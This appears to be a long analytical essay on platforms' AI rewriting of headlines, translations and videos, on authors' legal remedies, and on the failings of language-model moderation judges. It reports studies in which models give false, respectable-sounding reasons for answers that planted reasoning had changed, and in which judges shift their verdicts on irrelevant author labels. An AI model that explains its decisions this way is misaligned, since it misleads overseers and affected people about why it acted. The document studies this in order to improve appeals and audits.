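Translations are harder for authors to check than headlines. When Lula's campaign took Meta to Brazil's electoral court in October 2026, its filings cited comments whose meaning Meta's automatic translation had reversed. One was "Flávio futuro presidiário!!", which means "Flávio, future prisoner!!" Wallace reports that Meta translated it as "Flávio future president!!"

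A system that favours likely wording could have mistranslated "future prisoner" as "future president" for any candidate, since the Portuguese words look alike and "future president" is a far more common phrase. The mistake therefore need not have been political. It also may not have reached many voters, since Brazilians reading in Portuguese would have had the original. But anyone who relied on the translation saw a critic of Flávio Bolsonaro cheering for him, and the critic had no reason to check the translation.

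Platforms also alter videos. In 2025 YouTube processed some Shorts, its short videos, without telling their creators. The musician Rhett Shull compared one of his videos on YouTube and Instagram, and complained that YouTube's version gave his face "an oil painting effect", according to PetaPixel's *YouTube is Secretly Editing Users’ Videos Without Their Consent* (2025). He worried that viewers would think he had used AI, which he said "deeply misrepresents me", as Creator Handbook reports. Another creator, Mr. Bravo, adds grain to his videos to imitate old VHS tapes, and said the processing had removed it (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

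YouTube replied that it was using "traditional machine learning technology", not generative AI, to reduce blur and noise, according to RouteNote's *YouTube has been quietly editing creators’ videos with AI*. So no language model was involved, but the case is similar to that of the headlines. Software can't determine from the picture alone whether grain is a defect or a style the video's maker chose. After the complaints, YouTube promised an opt-out, according to Music AI's *YouTube Reverses Course on Secret AI Video Edits After Creator Backlash*.

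### How rewriting differs from removal and demotion

Removal and demotion reduce an author's readership, but rewriting can increase it, because a false headline such as "Steam Machine price revealed" is tempting to click. Her traffic figures may therefore look good while readers who find no price in the article blame her for misleading them.

Readers who don't click are worse off. Suppose 50,000 people see the drone headline and 4 percent open the story. Those 2,000 can find out that the ban still stands, but the other 48,000 may go on believing it has been lifted, and so see no reason to complain.

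An appeal against a rewrite is easier to decide than one against a removal, at least when the rewrite reverses the meaning. If the platform removes Mara's post as a threat, a reviewer may have to work out whether the voicemail exists. The digest headline presented the landlord's threat as hers, and anyone can find that mistake by comparing the headline with her post, whether or not the voicemail exists.

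Changes of emphasis are harder to judge on appeal. When The Verge published a story about how a new kind of screen makes text sharper, Google changed the headline to "New OLED Gaming Monitors Debut". The author can fairly complain that the new headline is dull and misses the point, but a reviewer could hardly call it false.

### Moral rights, false attribution and defamation

Many countries give authors a moral right of integrity, which they keep even after selling the copyright. Under the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, authors can object to a distortion or other modification of their work that would harm their honour or reputation.

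National laws contain large exceptions to this right, which otherwise seems to be what Ars Technica's writer needs. In Britain, it doesn't apply to work made for reporting current events, which would probably rule out claims by most journalists. A translation also doesn't count as a "treatment" that the author can object to, so a claim by someone in the Brazilian commenter's position would fail. The equivalent federal right in the United States covers certain works of visual art, such as paintings and sculptures, and excludes writing and video.

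British law also lets people sue when someone falsely credits a work to them. In 1998 the politician Alan Clark won such a case against the London *Evening Standard*, which had printed spoof diaries under his name and photograph. Each introduction named the real writer, but the judge found that many readers would still be misled. The case is a useful precedent for arguing that a warning hidden behind "See more" is not enough. However, a four-word headline may be too short to count as a work, and Google would answer that it never credited the headline to Ars Technica's writer.

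Defamation law protects reputations, so a claim depends on whose reputation the new words harm. Mara might have a claim over the digest if her neighbours recognised her. The drone headline contains no accusation against anyone. PCMag could argue that readers now think it publishes falsehoods, but in England a company has to show serious financial loss. The Brazilian commenter would probably fail as well, because most people don't think it disgraceful to support a presidential candidate.

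English courts also read a headline together with its article. In 1995 the House of Lords rejected a claim by two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours* over a newspaper's headline and doctored photographs, because the text below made the truth clear. Google could make the same argument about a rewritten headline that the linked story contradicts. The argument should be weaker when the story is on another company's site and most people never open it.

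American law is better for authors on platform liability. Platforms are generally immune from liability for what other people post, but that immunity may not cover a headline written by the platform's own model, which is arguably the platform's speech.

None of these claims would get a headline corrected while people were still reading it. The DSA's rules on reasons and appeals probably don't cover a rewrite made for convenience, so authors mostly depend on what platforms choose to offer.

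### When rewriting helps readers

A ban on rewriting would be a mistake. Most people could not read the Brazilian comment without automatic translation, and an imperfect translation is often better than none.

Human headlines can mislead too. Hollister found a Screen Rant headline in Discover that read "Star Wars Outlaws Free Download Available For Less Than 24 Hours". Readers had to get halfway down the article to learn that there was a single copy, for one winner in the UK. Google's model had left this headline unchanged. Changing it to "One UK player can win Star Wars Outlaws" would have saved many readers a wasted click. Discover also cut some original headlines off too early, and a good shortened version may be more accurate than a truncated original.

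The case is weaker for headlines than for translations because Google usually has an alternative. Jim Fisher, who wrote the PCMag story, told Hollister that if Google needs a summary, it can use the ones publications already submit for search engines. The commenter in Brazil, by contrast, hadn't supplied an English version.

### Comparing the remedies

Advance consent works well for headlines and video. Shull could have quickly told YouTube that he didn't want his face smoothed. Asking authors to approve each translation would be pointless, because few could judge a Hungarian version, but a platform can offer a single setting. Refusing consent also must not make someone's work less visible. Search Engine Journal reports that Discover's share of Google traffic to more than 400 publishers rose from 37 to about 68 percent. A publisher that would lose its Discover links by refusing AI headlines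 may accept them even if it dislikes them. Google could let publishers keep both their links and their own headlines.

A visible label takes almost no effort to add, and it should name whoever wrote the words. "Headline written by Google" beside the headline would protect Ars Technica better than a general warning that AI makes mistakes. It would help readers less, because they would know who wrote the headline but might still believe that Valve had announced a price.

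One-click access to the original lets readers check the model's version against it. This works well for headlines and videos but poorly for translations, because people who need a translation can't read the original. It also requires a working link. In October 2026, people found they could not click through to the sources of some AI summaries in Google Discover. Google called this a bug in an experiment and turned the experiment off, according to Southern (2026), in *Google: Disabled Discover Clicks Were A Bug In An Experiment*.

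The most useful remedy for authors is probably a right to restore the original at once. A platform can restore a headline automatically, without deciding who was right, because it has no objection to the original, which is already public. By contrast, when it has removed a post for breaking a rule, it needs to review the case before putting the post back. Automatic restoration largely answers the CMA's worry about complaints from a huge number of websites, since it needs no reviewer and costs little more to run for a million publishers than for ten.

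The button has limits, because Screen Rant could use it to restore its misleading headline. Google would then have to show that headline or stop recommending the story, and dropping the story would be a demotion that should come with notice. An overview drawn from five sites has no single original to restore, but each publisher could have its name and picture removed. Authors also need to know what wording readers saw. Google could add that wording to the report it already gives publishers, and Meta could show the Brazilian commenter the English version translated back into Portuguese, where "futuro presidente" would have exposed the mistake immediately.

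If Google restores PCMag's headline after 50,000 people have seen a false rewrite, only later readers benefit. A correction in the same feed could reach many of those who saw the false one. Google counts a view when a link scrolls onto the screen, so it could probably work out which signed-in users need the correction. Few people would want a second notification because the first had made a story about monitors sound boring, so Google should limit corrections to errors that change what a reader might believe or do, such as a false claim that a ban has ended or that a tenant threatened someone.

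## Which errors of a language model judge an appeal can find

The mistake in the digest headline was easy to find. Errors in a verdict or a ranking are often harder, because the cause may lie in somebody else's post, in a label attached to the author's own post, or in a pattern across thousands of authors. An appeal shows a reviewer one post, one policy and the author's evidence, so it can find only the errors that this material reveals.

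### Missing context and wrong facts

An appeal works best when the author has information the model didn't have, such as Mara's voicemail and the neighbour's reply confirming it.

Reddit's moderation records contain many corrections of this kind. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed five years of records from 24 Reddit communities, covering about 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content. Many of the removals by bots relied on keyword lists. One bot removed a comment by a self-described "europoor" because the word was on a list meant to catch racism. Another removed a comment containing "entrenched" because a filter for a banned topic matched the letters "tren". In 93 percent of the disputes that a bot began and a person ended, the bot removed the comment and a person approved it straight afterwards.

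The records end in November 2022, before moderators had tools like ChatGPT, and a current model is unlikely to misread "entrenched". But even a model that reads every word correctly may lack the fact that decides the case. A reviewer can correct the resulting error if the appeal form accepts evidence and the platform shows the reviewer the surrounding thread.

### Posts on which reviewers disagree

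About one in seven of the Reddit decisions came from cases in which moderators contradicted each other. Trolling made up almost 10 percent of the disputed cases but 5 percent of the undisputed ones, probably because identifying it depends on what the author intended. When one human moderator overruled another, the one who overruled had on average 51 days more experience. The communities were mostly political or controversial and had chosen to publish their records, so disputes may be rarer elsewhere.

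Alipour and colleagues also gave six language models 24,000 of these cases, along with each community's description and rules. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.61 on cases that human moderators had handled without dispute and 0.51 on cases where they disagreed. Random guessing would score up to about 0.5 on this measure. Newer models would probably do better on the clear cases, but they may not improve much on the disputed ones, because the answer counted as correct was the decision of whichever moderator acted last.

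Recent models agree fairly well. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 the full Bluesky policy and 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already labelled. The models' agreement was 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The two researchers who reviewed the models' disagreements had a kappa of only 0.27. For posts that one model called rude and the other safe, the researchers favoured the same decision 40 percent of the time.

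A bigger panel doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 60 percent of trained reviewers would remove Mara's post and the rest would keep it. A majority of three reviewers drawn at random would remove it 65 percent of the time, and a majority of nine would remove it 73 percent of the time. The larger panel is more predictable, but its vote isn't evidence that the minority misread the post. Mara still gets a hearing, and the people who write the policy can learn from a split vote that their rule is unclear.

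### Verdicts that depend on other people's posts

To save money, engineers often put many posts into one prompt and ask the model for a verdict on each. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites a study in which this cut the cost of processing text by more than 80 percent. The method assumes that the verdict on one post doesn't depend on the others in the batch. To test that assumption, Xie and Alanwar gave five small open models 2,000 social media comments to grade for harm, 2,000 short answers by students and 2,000 reviews, first one at a time and then in random batches of 25.

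Moving a comment or a student's answer to another random batch changed the model's decision in 11 to 22 percent of cases. Trivial edits, such as renaming the items or rewording the instruction, changed at most 8.4 percent of decisions. In four larger models, a new batch changed 6 to 15 percent. The figure for restaurant reviews was only 3 to 4 percent, because it is usually obvious whether the reviewer liked the restaurant. The study included no frontier models, which may be more consistent.

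The order of the items and the item's own position accounted for most of the effect. A model writes its verdicts one after another, so when it judges the twelfth post, its context already includes its first eleven verdicts. Replacing those earlier verdicts with ones from another batch, while leaving the texts unchanged, changed 7 to 23 percent of decisions.

Accuracy can stay the same while verdicts change, as in Spotify's test of reworded policies. Suppose a model judges the same 1,000 posts twice, grouped into different batches, and misjudges 200 each time, with 120 posts misjudged both times. Its accuracy is 80 percent each time, yet 160 authors get a different verdict for reasons unrelated to their posts.

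Mara can't know which other posts were in the prompt with hers. A reviewer who reads her post alone might overturn the removal, but would conclude that the model had misread the post. If the post is borderline, the reviewer may find the removal defensible and uphold it, even though the model would have left the post up in most other batches.

The platform can find this error with a rerun under fixed conditions: the same model, the same version of the policy and no other posts in the prompt. Putting the post into another random batch would be a lottery. If the model removes a post in a share *p* of all possible batches, two random batches disagree about it with probability

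2 × *p* × (1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.3, that is 42 percent. A new batch would restore Mara's post 70 percent of the time, but it would also let through 30 percent of the real threats that the model removes in 70 percent of batches.

Majority voting only partly removes the effect of judging items in batches. When Xie and Alanwar had the models judge each batch in nine different orders and took the majority verdict, more than half of the differences between batches remained. In 8 to 18 percent of cases, the majority verdict over fifteen random batches still differed from the verdict the item got when judged alone.

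Neither judging posts alone nor judging them in batches was clearly more accurate, so the verdict on a post judged alone isn't necessarily right. But that verdict doesn't depend on which other posts arrived at the same time, and the platform can reproduce it later. Batching can also change how strict the model is overall. Gemma 4 rated 49 percent of the comments as harmful when it judged them alone, but only 31 percent in batches. A platform that started batching to cut costs could therefore enforce its policy less strictly without changing the policy's wording.

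Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time. A platform can avoid most of the extra computation by processing the policy text once and reusing the result for every post.

### Labels that name the author

A prompt may also contain information about who wrote the post. Haverals and Martin (2026) tested how much an author label affects judgments of style in *The Human-Authorship Halo*. They took 30 passages from *Exercises in Style*, in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial incident in many styles, and had GPT-4 write a version of each. Then 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the style. The table shows how often they chose GPT-4's version.

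| | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| Language models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

The models had no preference between the texts until they saw labels saying who wrote them. Their support for GPT-4's versions was 34.3 percentage points higher when the label credited a human than when it credited GPT-4. For people the difference was 13.7 points. The plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" influenced the models similarly, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the effect.

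A label can also have the opposite effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to pick 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200, so that writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. The models then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it credited "another language model", regardless of which model had made it.

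If this carries over to moderation, a model reviewing a removal might be less likely to overturn it if told that the first verdict was its own. This is a guess, because the study did not test appeals, but a platform can avoid the risk by leaving that information out of the prompt.

The most recent evidence is *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), in which GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon scored the quality of four human-written texts from 0 to 10. Each model scored each text 152 times under each of six filenames, such as "Document_from_Chen" and "Document_from_ChatGPT". Compared with a neutral filename or Popov's first name, Sergey, naming an AI model as the source lowered a text's score by an average of 0.09 points with GPT and 0.20 with Gemini, but raised it by 0.12 with Claude.

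The effects on single texts were often much larger than the average effects. Claude scored an article about junior chess 0.77 points higher when the filename included a rival model's name than when it included no name. Gemini scored "Chen" only 0.05 points below "Sergey" on average, but 0.24 points above on one text and 0.35 points below on another. An auditor who looked only at averages could therefore report almost no bias even though individual authors gained or lost a good deal.

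This could matter for Mara if she used an AI tool to correct her English. Popov points out that EU law now requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, and a platform might pass such a mark on to its judge. Mara could complain that her name or the mark had counted against her, but a reviewer couldn't tell from her post whether either had.

A rerun can find out. The platform judges the post several times with the label and several times without it, and keeps everything else the same. The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. If scores for the same text and label have a standard deviation σ, the runs needed under each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference Δ at the 5 percent level are roughly

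*n* = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

If σ is 0.3, about what Popov's results imply for Claude, detecting a difference of 0.5 takes six runs with the label and six without. Detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 140 of each. Rerunning the judge is therefore an easy way to find an effect large enough to matter to one author, but finding small effects requires a study of many posts. If the policy doesn't treat AI-generated posts differently, removing the label before any post reaches the judge takes even less work.

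### A taste for model-written text

Model-written text keeps its style when the label naming its author is removed. *AI-AI Bias* (2024), a study by Laurito and colleagues published in PNAS in 2025, tested whether models choose such text without being told who wrote it. For each of 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries, five models each wrote a version to compare with a human one. The same models then chose between the versions, seeing each pair in both orders.

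Language model judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent of the time. Futurism reports that the human comparison used only 13 research assistants, who slightly preferred the model's versions for films and papers. But a few unusual assistants probably don't explain a gap of more than 40 points on products.

These results could mean that each model favours its own writing, or that all of them favour the same kind of text. If they all favour the same kind, appealing from one company's model to another's won't help an author. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the study's public data to separate the two explanations. GPT-4 might favour its own text only because every model does, so Żatuchin adjusted for how much the judges as a group favoured each writer and how strongly each judge favoured model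 text in general, then measured any remaining preference models showed for their own work.

The remaining gap was 1.9 percentage points. Shuffling which judge counted as the writer's own model produced a gap at least that large 14 percent of the time, so it could easily be chance. The method had a 97 percent chance of detecting a five-point gap, which makes a large preference for their own writing unlikely in these five models, all of which are now old. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands and says the question bears on its business, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

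Żatuchin ran the same test on an earlier experiment, in which models answered questions using either a retrieved passage or one that a model had written. The advantage for a model's own text was about 15 points. This may be mainly because the model's passage repeats the answer it would give without a passage, rather than because of style. On a platform, a judge with this bias might favour posts that match the claims it would generate itself over posts that report something new.

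In hiring, the style of a résumé could hurt an applicant's chances. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, had seven models rewrite 2,245 human-written résumés and compare the versions. After controlling for quality, they measured a bias of 67 to 82 percent in favour of a model's own version over the human one. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés.

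Comparing a model's text with a person's can't show whether the model prefers its own writing in particular, because it might have preferred any model's text. When the résumé models compared their work with each other's, DeepSeek-V3 strongly favoured its own résumés over Llama's, while GPT-4o and Llama had no consistent preference. Either kind of preference would put an applicant who wrote without a model's help at the same disadvantage.

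The result is similar for stories. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models. Human readers and a language model judge scored them for creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing who had written them. The readers' scores for the two groups did not differ significantly on nine of the eleven scales. The judge scored the model-written stories higher on all eleven, and gave every one of them full marks for creativity, originality and four other qualities, so a human-written story could at best tie with them on those six.

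The preference isn't universal, since the models that compared Queneau with GPT-4 split almost evenly when they had no labels. Current models also differ in how they score their own family's writing. In a second experiment with 90 model-written texts, Popov found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored it 0.34 points higher than expected and Gemini 4 Argon 0.55 higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored it 0.28 lower.

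Chae and colleagues found that most of their ten judges gave their own story ingredients higher scores than other models' when there were no labels. But the preference disappeared once they adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by comparing only answers that two other models had scored almost equally. Of their 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down, according to Żatuchin. Because the bias varies between models, a platform has to test the one it uses rather than rely on a general finding about language models.

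Mara couldn't find this error in her own case. Suppose one place is left in the feed, and the judge must choose between her plain warning and an equally useful notice that a neighbour polished with ChatGPT. A neutral judge would give her the place half the time, while one that chooses polished text 80 percent of the time would give it to her one time in five. She would lose often under either judge, so she can learn almost nothing about the judge's bias from losing once. A reviewer couldn't help much either, because her post contains no mistake and no rule sets where it should rank.

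An auditor can measure the preference by having a model polish a sample of posts without changing the facts, and checking how far they rise in the ranking. The platform can then try to reduce it. Xu and colleagues cut the bias against human-written résumés by 17 to 63 percent, either by telling the models to ignore who had written a résumé or by combining their votes with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own work. Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5 percent on average by having judges compare answers on one quality at a time. A good deal of bias remained in both cases, so the auditor would have to measure again after the platform made such changes.

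### A bias that no single case reveals

The same difficulty arises when a judge treats one group, such as speakers of a dialect, worse than another. There is little direct evidence about current models. The leaked figures on Meta's wrongful deletion of Arabic posts concern older tools. Majumdar and colleagues did not test for group bias, and Chae and colleagues worked only in English.

Majumdar and colleagues note that such a bias can harm either the people who write posts or the people whom posts attack. In an earlier run of Xie and Alanwar's experiment, Gemma 4 flagged 58 percent of the comments that targeted a race when it judged them one at a time, but 35 percent when it judged them in batches. If many of those comments were abusive, batching left their targets with less protection, and the people who wrote the unflagged comments had no reason to appeal.

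Suppose a platform's judge demotes 10 percent of posts in standard English and, because of a bias, 13 percent of equally acceptable posts in Mara's dialect. Of every 13 demotions in the dialect, 10 would have happened anyway and three are due to the bias. Nothing distinguishes those three from the rest, since all 13 authors get the same notice and a reviewer may find something in each post that could justify the verdict.

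Counting her own demotions wouldn't help Mara much. If she wrote 100 posts, she would expect 13 demotions instead of 10, but about one in five authors with a 10 percent risk would also have 13 or more by chance.

An auditor who compares the two groups needs enough posts to tell the bias from luck. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent level, the number in each group is roughly

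*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80 percent. With *p*₁ = 0.10 and *p*₂ = 0.13:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009 ≈ 1,770

So the auditor needs about 1,770 posts in each group, or 3,540 in total. A large platform can easily collect that many, but Mara has no realistic way to. Even if the platform published the 10 percent figure and she had to collect only her own posts, she would need about 840. At two posts a day, that would take more than a year, and the platform would probably have changed its model by then.

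The auditor needs many more posts when the gap is small. About 200 in each group are enough if the dialect's rate is 20 percent, but about 6,700 are needed if it is 11.5 percent. Collecting that many would take more than a year in a language with only 500 posts a month, so speakers of small languages are the hardest to protect in this way.

An auditor who tests many groups should also expect false alarms. If the auditor tests 20 languages at the 5 percent level and there is no bias, one test on average will still come out significant. The auditor should repeat any surprising result on new posts before announcing it.

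Paired tests, which compare two versions of each post that differ only in dialect, need fewer posts. If rewriting posts in the dialect changes the verdict from acceptable to demoted for 4 percent of them and from demoted to acceptable for 1 percent, the gap is again three points, but about 430 pairs are enough to detect it.

### Choosing the right check

These errors differ in who can find them and how.

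| Error | What would reveal it | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacked context or had a fact wrong | The author's evidence or the thread | Appeal |
| Reviewers disagree about what the rule means | A split vote | Appeal, then a clearer rule |
| The verdict depended on other posts in the batch | A different verdict when the model judges the post alone | Rerun |
| A label naming the author moved the score | A different score without the label | Rerun if the effect is large, otherwise an audit |
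| The judge favours model-written text | Polished copies of the same posts rank higher | Audit |
| The judge treats one group slightly worse | Different rates over thousands of posts | Audit |

Mara can't tell from a notice which of these happened to her, so she shouldn't have to know which check to ask for. When she appeals, the platform could automatically rerun her post, first alone and without labels, then with the voicemail added. If the first rerun clears the post, the original verdict was unstable. If only the second does, the model was probably missing context. The platform should run each version several times, because one changed verdict could be chance.

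A person should still decide the appeal, preferably before seeing the results. A rerun that gives the same verdict shows only that the model is consistent.

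## Whether a model's explanation gives the true reason and a way to put things right

When the platform acts on Mara's post, she sees only the explanation in the notice, which a language model may have written. She might want three different things from it: a justification showing that the post falls under a rule, a causal account of what led the model to its verdict, and advice on what she could change to get a different result.

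### A sound justification that fails at the rest

Suppose Mara posts again and this time really breaks the rules. She includes her landlord's home address and mobile number, and the platform forbids publishing either. The prompt also contains a note that other users have reported her account. The model removes the post and explains, "Your post gives a private person's home address." An engineer then tries four versions:

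| What the model receives | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The post as written, with the note about reports | Removed |
| The post as written, without the note | Left up |
| The post without the address, with the note | Removed |
| The post without the address or the phone number, with the note | Left up |

The explanation justifies the removal, because the post contains an address and the rule forbids it. But it is a poor account of why the model removed the post, which would have stayed up if nobody had reported Mara. It also doesn't help her fix the post, because if she deletes the address and tries again, the model will remove the post for containing a phone number.

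### Advice to people whose requests are refused

*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) measured how often explanations fail as advice. It turned seven rule systems, including US rules on food assistance, student aid and public housing, into programs that each decide cases from a short list of facts. The program for public housing rules uses ten facts with 2,304 possible combinations, so a computer can check them all. For any refusal, the computer can find every set of facts that is enough by itself for a refusal, and check whether changing the facts named in an explanation could lead to approval. The request stays fixed, because telling a student to apply for a different grant doesn't help.

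In one case, a family had assets above the $100,000 limit and owned a suitable home, either of which rules out public housing. Gemma-4-12B explained that the assets were too high and cited the right regulation. If the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

Let *R*₁, …, *R*ₖ be the sets of changeable facts that are each enough for a refusal, and let *C* be the changeable facts that the explanation names. Changing the facts in *C* can lead to approval exactly when

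*C* ∩ *R*ᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i*

The explanation must name at least one fact from each set. Naming only the assets doesn't address the home. Giving a single reason is enough only if that reason shares a fact with all the others. For example, if one sentence in a post broke the rules on both threats and harassment, deleting it would solve both problems.

Twenty models explained refusals that had several reasons. The table shows how often the explanations named facts whose change could have led to approval.

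| Separate reasons for the refusal | Small open models | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 84% |

These figures come from a lenient test, which counts an explanation as a success if any change to the facts it names would work, even a change it never suggested. Arunkumar also had 13 models, most of them small, address the applicant directly, and then made exactly the changes they proposed. These changes led to approval in 8 to 56 percent of cases, depending on the model.

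Three language model judges then rated explanations from 1 to 5. When asked whether the reasons were correct, they gave 84 to 89 percent of the explanations a 4 or 5, since most of the reasons were true. But these ratings were almost no help in finding useful advice. Given one explanation that offered a way to put things right and one that didn't, the best judge, GPT-6 Luna, rated the useful one higher 62 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50 percent by chance. When the judges were asked whether changing the named facts would work, GPT-6 Luna's figure rose to 97 percent. Qwen3.8-27B reached only 67 percent on that question, so a platform needs a capable judge as well as the right question.

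Telling a model to name every rule behind the refusal helped all 14 open models that had much room to improve, by 14 to 61 percentage points. In a test on three models, asking what the applicant should change made almost no difference.

In this study a fixed program made the decisions and the language models only explained them. Parts of moderation work the same way. X's visibility system applies fixed checks to labels, and a post may carry several labels, any one of which would hide it from strangers. X could compute the full list of these labels and give it to the author. If some of them concern things that no edit can change, an honest explanation has to include that fact.

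When a language model makes the decision itself, nobody can list every sufficient reason in this way. The platform has to test a change by editing the post and running the model again, because models are unreliable at predicting their own verdicts. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited film reviews and pairs of sentences to try to change their own decisions. The edits worked 23 to 61 percent of the time, and generally more often for larger models. So a platform shouldn't promise Mara that deleting a sentence will save her post unless it has tested that edit. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) recommends testing such edits in a new conversation, since the earlier verdict can bias the later one.

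### Explanations that leave out the cause

Testing whether an explanation gives the real cause is harder, because researchers usually don't know the cause either. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, addressed this by keeping the texts fixed and changing only irrelevant labels. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries, with labels that credited one summary to a language model and the other to older software. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases written by one model, so there was no good reason to prefer either.

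The judges first gave a verdict with the labels swapped. When the researchers corrected the labels, the judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 percent of cases. Telling them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency barely helped. In a third method, the judges first wrote notes with quotations from the texts, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which they could no longer edit. These judges changed their verdicts in only 5 to 22 percent of cases. Part of the improvement probably came from ties. With the labels hidden, these judges called 82 to 94 percent of the equivalent pairs a tie, while the ordinary judges almost never did.

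The explanations also changed when the verdict didn't. Some of this may be harmless rewording, but with Mistral-7B about 43 percent of the explanations used language that matched the label, compared with 10 percent or less for three of the other models.

An explanation organised by criteria may look more trustworthy than it is. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, judges given criteria were more likely than those without to favour it and to repeat the padding in their explanations. The study covered only summaries and small, fairly old models, and gave no confidence intervals. Still, a platform could easily try the locked notes on posts by having the model quote the passage, the rule and any exception before it gives a verdict.

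Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, changed models' answers by inserting text into their reasoning, so they knew the true cause of the change. They gave three open models that write out their reasoning before answering 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." The models included the expected item, here Einstein, more than 99 percent of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the reasoning telling the model to leave Einstein out, for a reason that was either outrageous (hatred of humans) or mild (pseudoscientists misuse his name). With the inserted sentence, the expected item appeared in only 7 to 44 percent of answers.

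Next, they asked each model why it had left the item out. The table shows how often each model gave the planted reason as its own.

| Model | Outrageous reason | Mild reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18% | 71% |

Many of the other answers gave respectable explanations, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher than the table shows, because the researchers counted only clear admissions and also seem to have asked the question after lists that included the item, when there was nothing to admit.

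Planting a thought is artificial, and the study excluded closed models because their reasoning isn't public. But the planted sentences changed the answers, so written reasoning can affect what a model concludes. A platform that saves what the model wrote before its verdict therefore has better evidence than one that asks for an explanation after the author complains, though the saved reasoning may also be incomplete.

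The closest evidence from moderation is ambiguous. Majumdar and colleagues had models quote the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their verdicts. When Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 gave the same verdict, the rules they cited most often were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82. When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. We would expect this pattern whether the models follow the rules they cite or choose a verdict first and then look for rules to fit it.

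### When the stated rule is enough

Mara may not need to know what inside the model caused the decision. If the notice shows that the platform treated the landlord's threat as hers, a reviewer can decide who is right by reading the post and the policy.

Courts work in much the same way, since judges can't inspect an official's mind either. Brandes (2026) explains in *Record Sufficiency* that American courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not replace them, because the people challenging it would then have to keep responding to new ones. EU law also treats inadequate reasons as a defect, whether or not the decision was lawful in substance.

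This is a good reply to the complaint that a model's explanation is worthless unless it reveals the model's workings. But it helps Mara only if the platform accepts the same rule. The platform should save its explanation with the decision and have the reviewer judge that explanation. If the reviewer rejects it, the post should go back up. If the platform then finds that the post breaks another rule, it should make a new decision that she can appeal. Meta gave one reason for suspending the No Kings account and a different one the next day, which is what the courts' rule is meant to prevent.

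The comparison with courts fails when enforcement is uneven. Suppose 100 people publish someone's address and the model removes only the ten posts whose authors had been reported before. All ten explanations are correct under the rules, so all ten appeals fail. The removals are unfair because the earlier reports caused them, and only an audit, or a rerun without the note telling the model about those reports, would reveal this. The comparison is also little help with ordinary ranking, where no rule justifies the result and an explanation could give only the cause.

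### What platforms write in their statements of reasons

Platforms in the EU must send their statements of reasons to authors and to the DSA Transparency Database, a public database run by the European Commission. The database does not include the content itself or personal data. By November 16, 2026, it listed more than 4.7 billion statements.

Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms, nearly all from a single day that month. In 18 of the statements, or 24 under a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. The one statement that passed under both readings said that a browser extension had asked for two named permissions it didn't use, a claim its developer could easily check. Another platform had entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. None of the 25 statements contained enough information for someone to repeat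 the decision.

A language model did the grading and Brandes checked it, so 18 out of 25 is only a rough indication. Authors may also receive more information than the database does. For example, the message to an author must explain how to appeal, but the database has no field for this.

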